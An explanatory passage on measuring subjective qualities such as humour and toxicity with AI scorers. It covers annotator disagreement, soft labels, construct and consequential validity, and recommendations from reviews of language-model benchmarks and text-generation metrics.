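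In this case, a scorer that gives each joke a single score for all readers could have a correlation of at most √0.3, or 0.55, with one person's ratings. A scorer fitted to that person's taste could reach √0.8, or 0.89. Better training data for the first scorer would not close this gap.

Majority labels discard how much annotators disagreed. If six out of ten people laugh at one joke and four out of ten at another, the first is labelled "funny" and the second "unfunny", though only two more people laughed at the first. Xu and colleagues left out comments that between 10 and 50 per cent of annotators had called toxic, so their classifiers were not trained on many of the disputed cases. Welbl and colleagues instead trained their classifier to predict the share of annotators who found a comment toxic. A humour scorer trained this way could estimate what share of people would laugh at a joke.

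Hartmann and colleagues recommend recording how disagreement varies with annotators' backgrounds instead of averaging it away, which would show the experimenter which people disagree. A joke about airport security may amuse frequent flyers and annoy people whom guards often search. If most of the raters are from the first group, a model optimised for their average rating will tell more jokes that annoy the second group.

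### What reviews of AI measurement recommend

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought much of this thinking to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They distinguish a construct, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, from its operationalisation, such as a score based on past arrests. Such a score can measure crime poorly even if it counts arrests accurately, because police don't patrol every neighbourhood equally. They recommend stating the assumptions that link a score to its construct and testing them with several kinds of evidence, including convergent and discriminant validity.

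Andrew Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. They recommend that researchers define the phenomenon they want to measure, make sure the tasks measure only that phenomenon, choose representative examples, analyse errors, and explain why a good result on the benchmark is evidence of the ability it is named after.

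Reviews of text generation have found similar gaps. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) argues that the use of an automatic metric depends entirely on studies of its correlation with human judgement. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) still found papers that used unsuitable metrics, omitted implementation details or reported no correlations with human judgement.

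Jacobs and Wallach also discuss consequential validity, which concerns what happens once people start using a measure. For example, a university ranking may change how universities spend their money and may then become a worse guide to their teaching.
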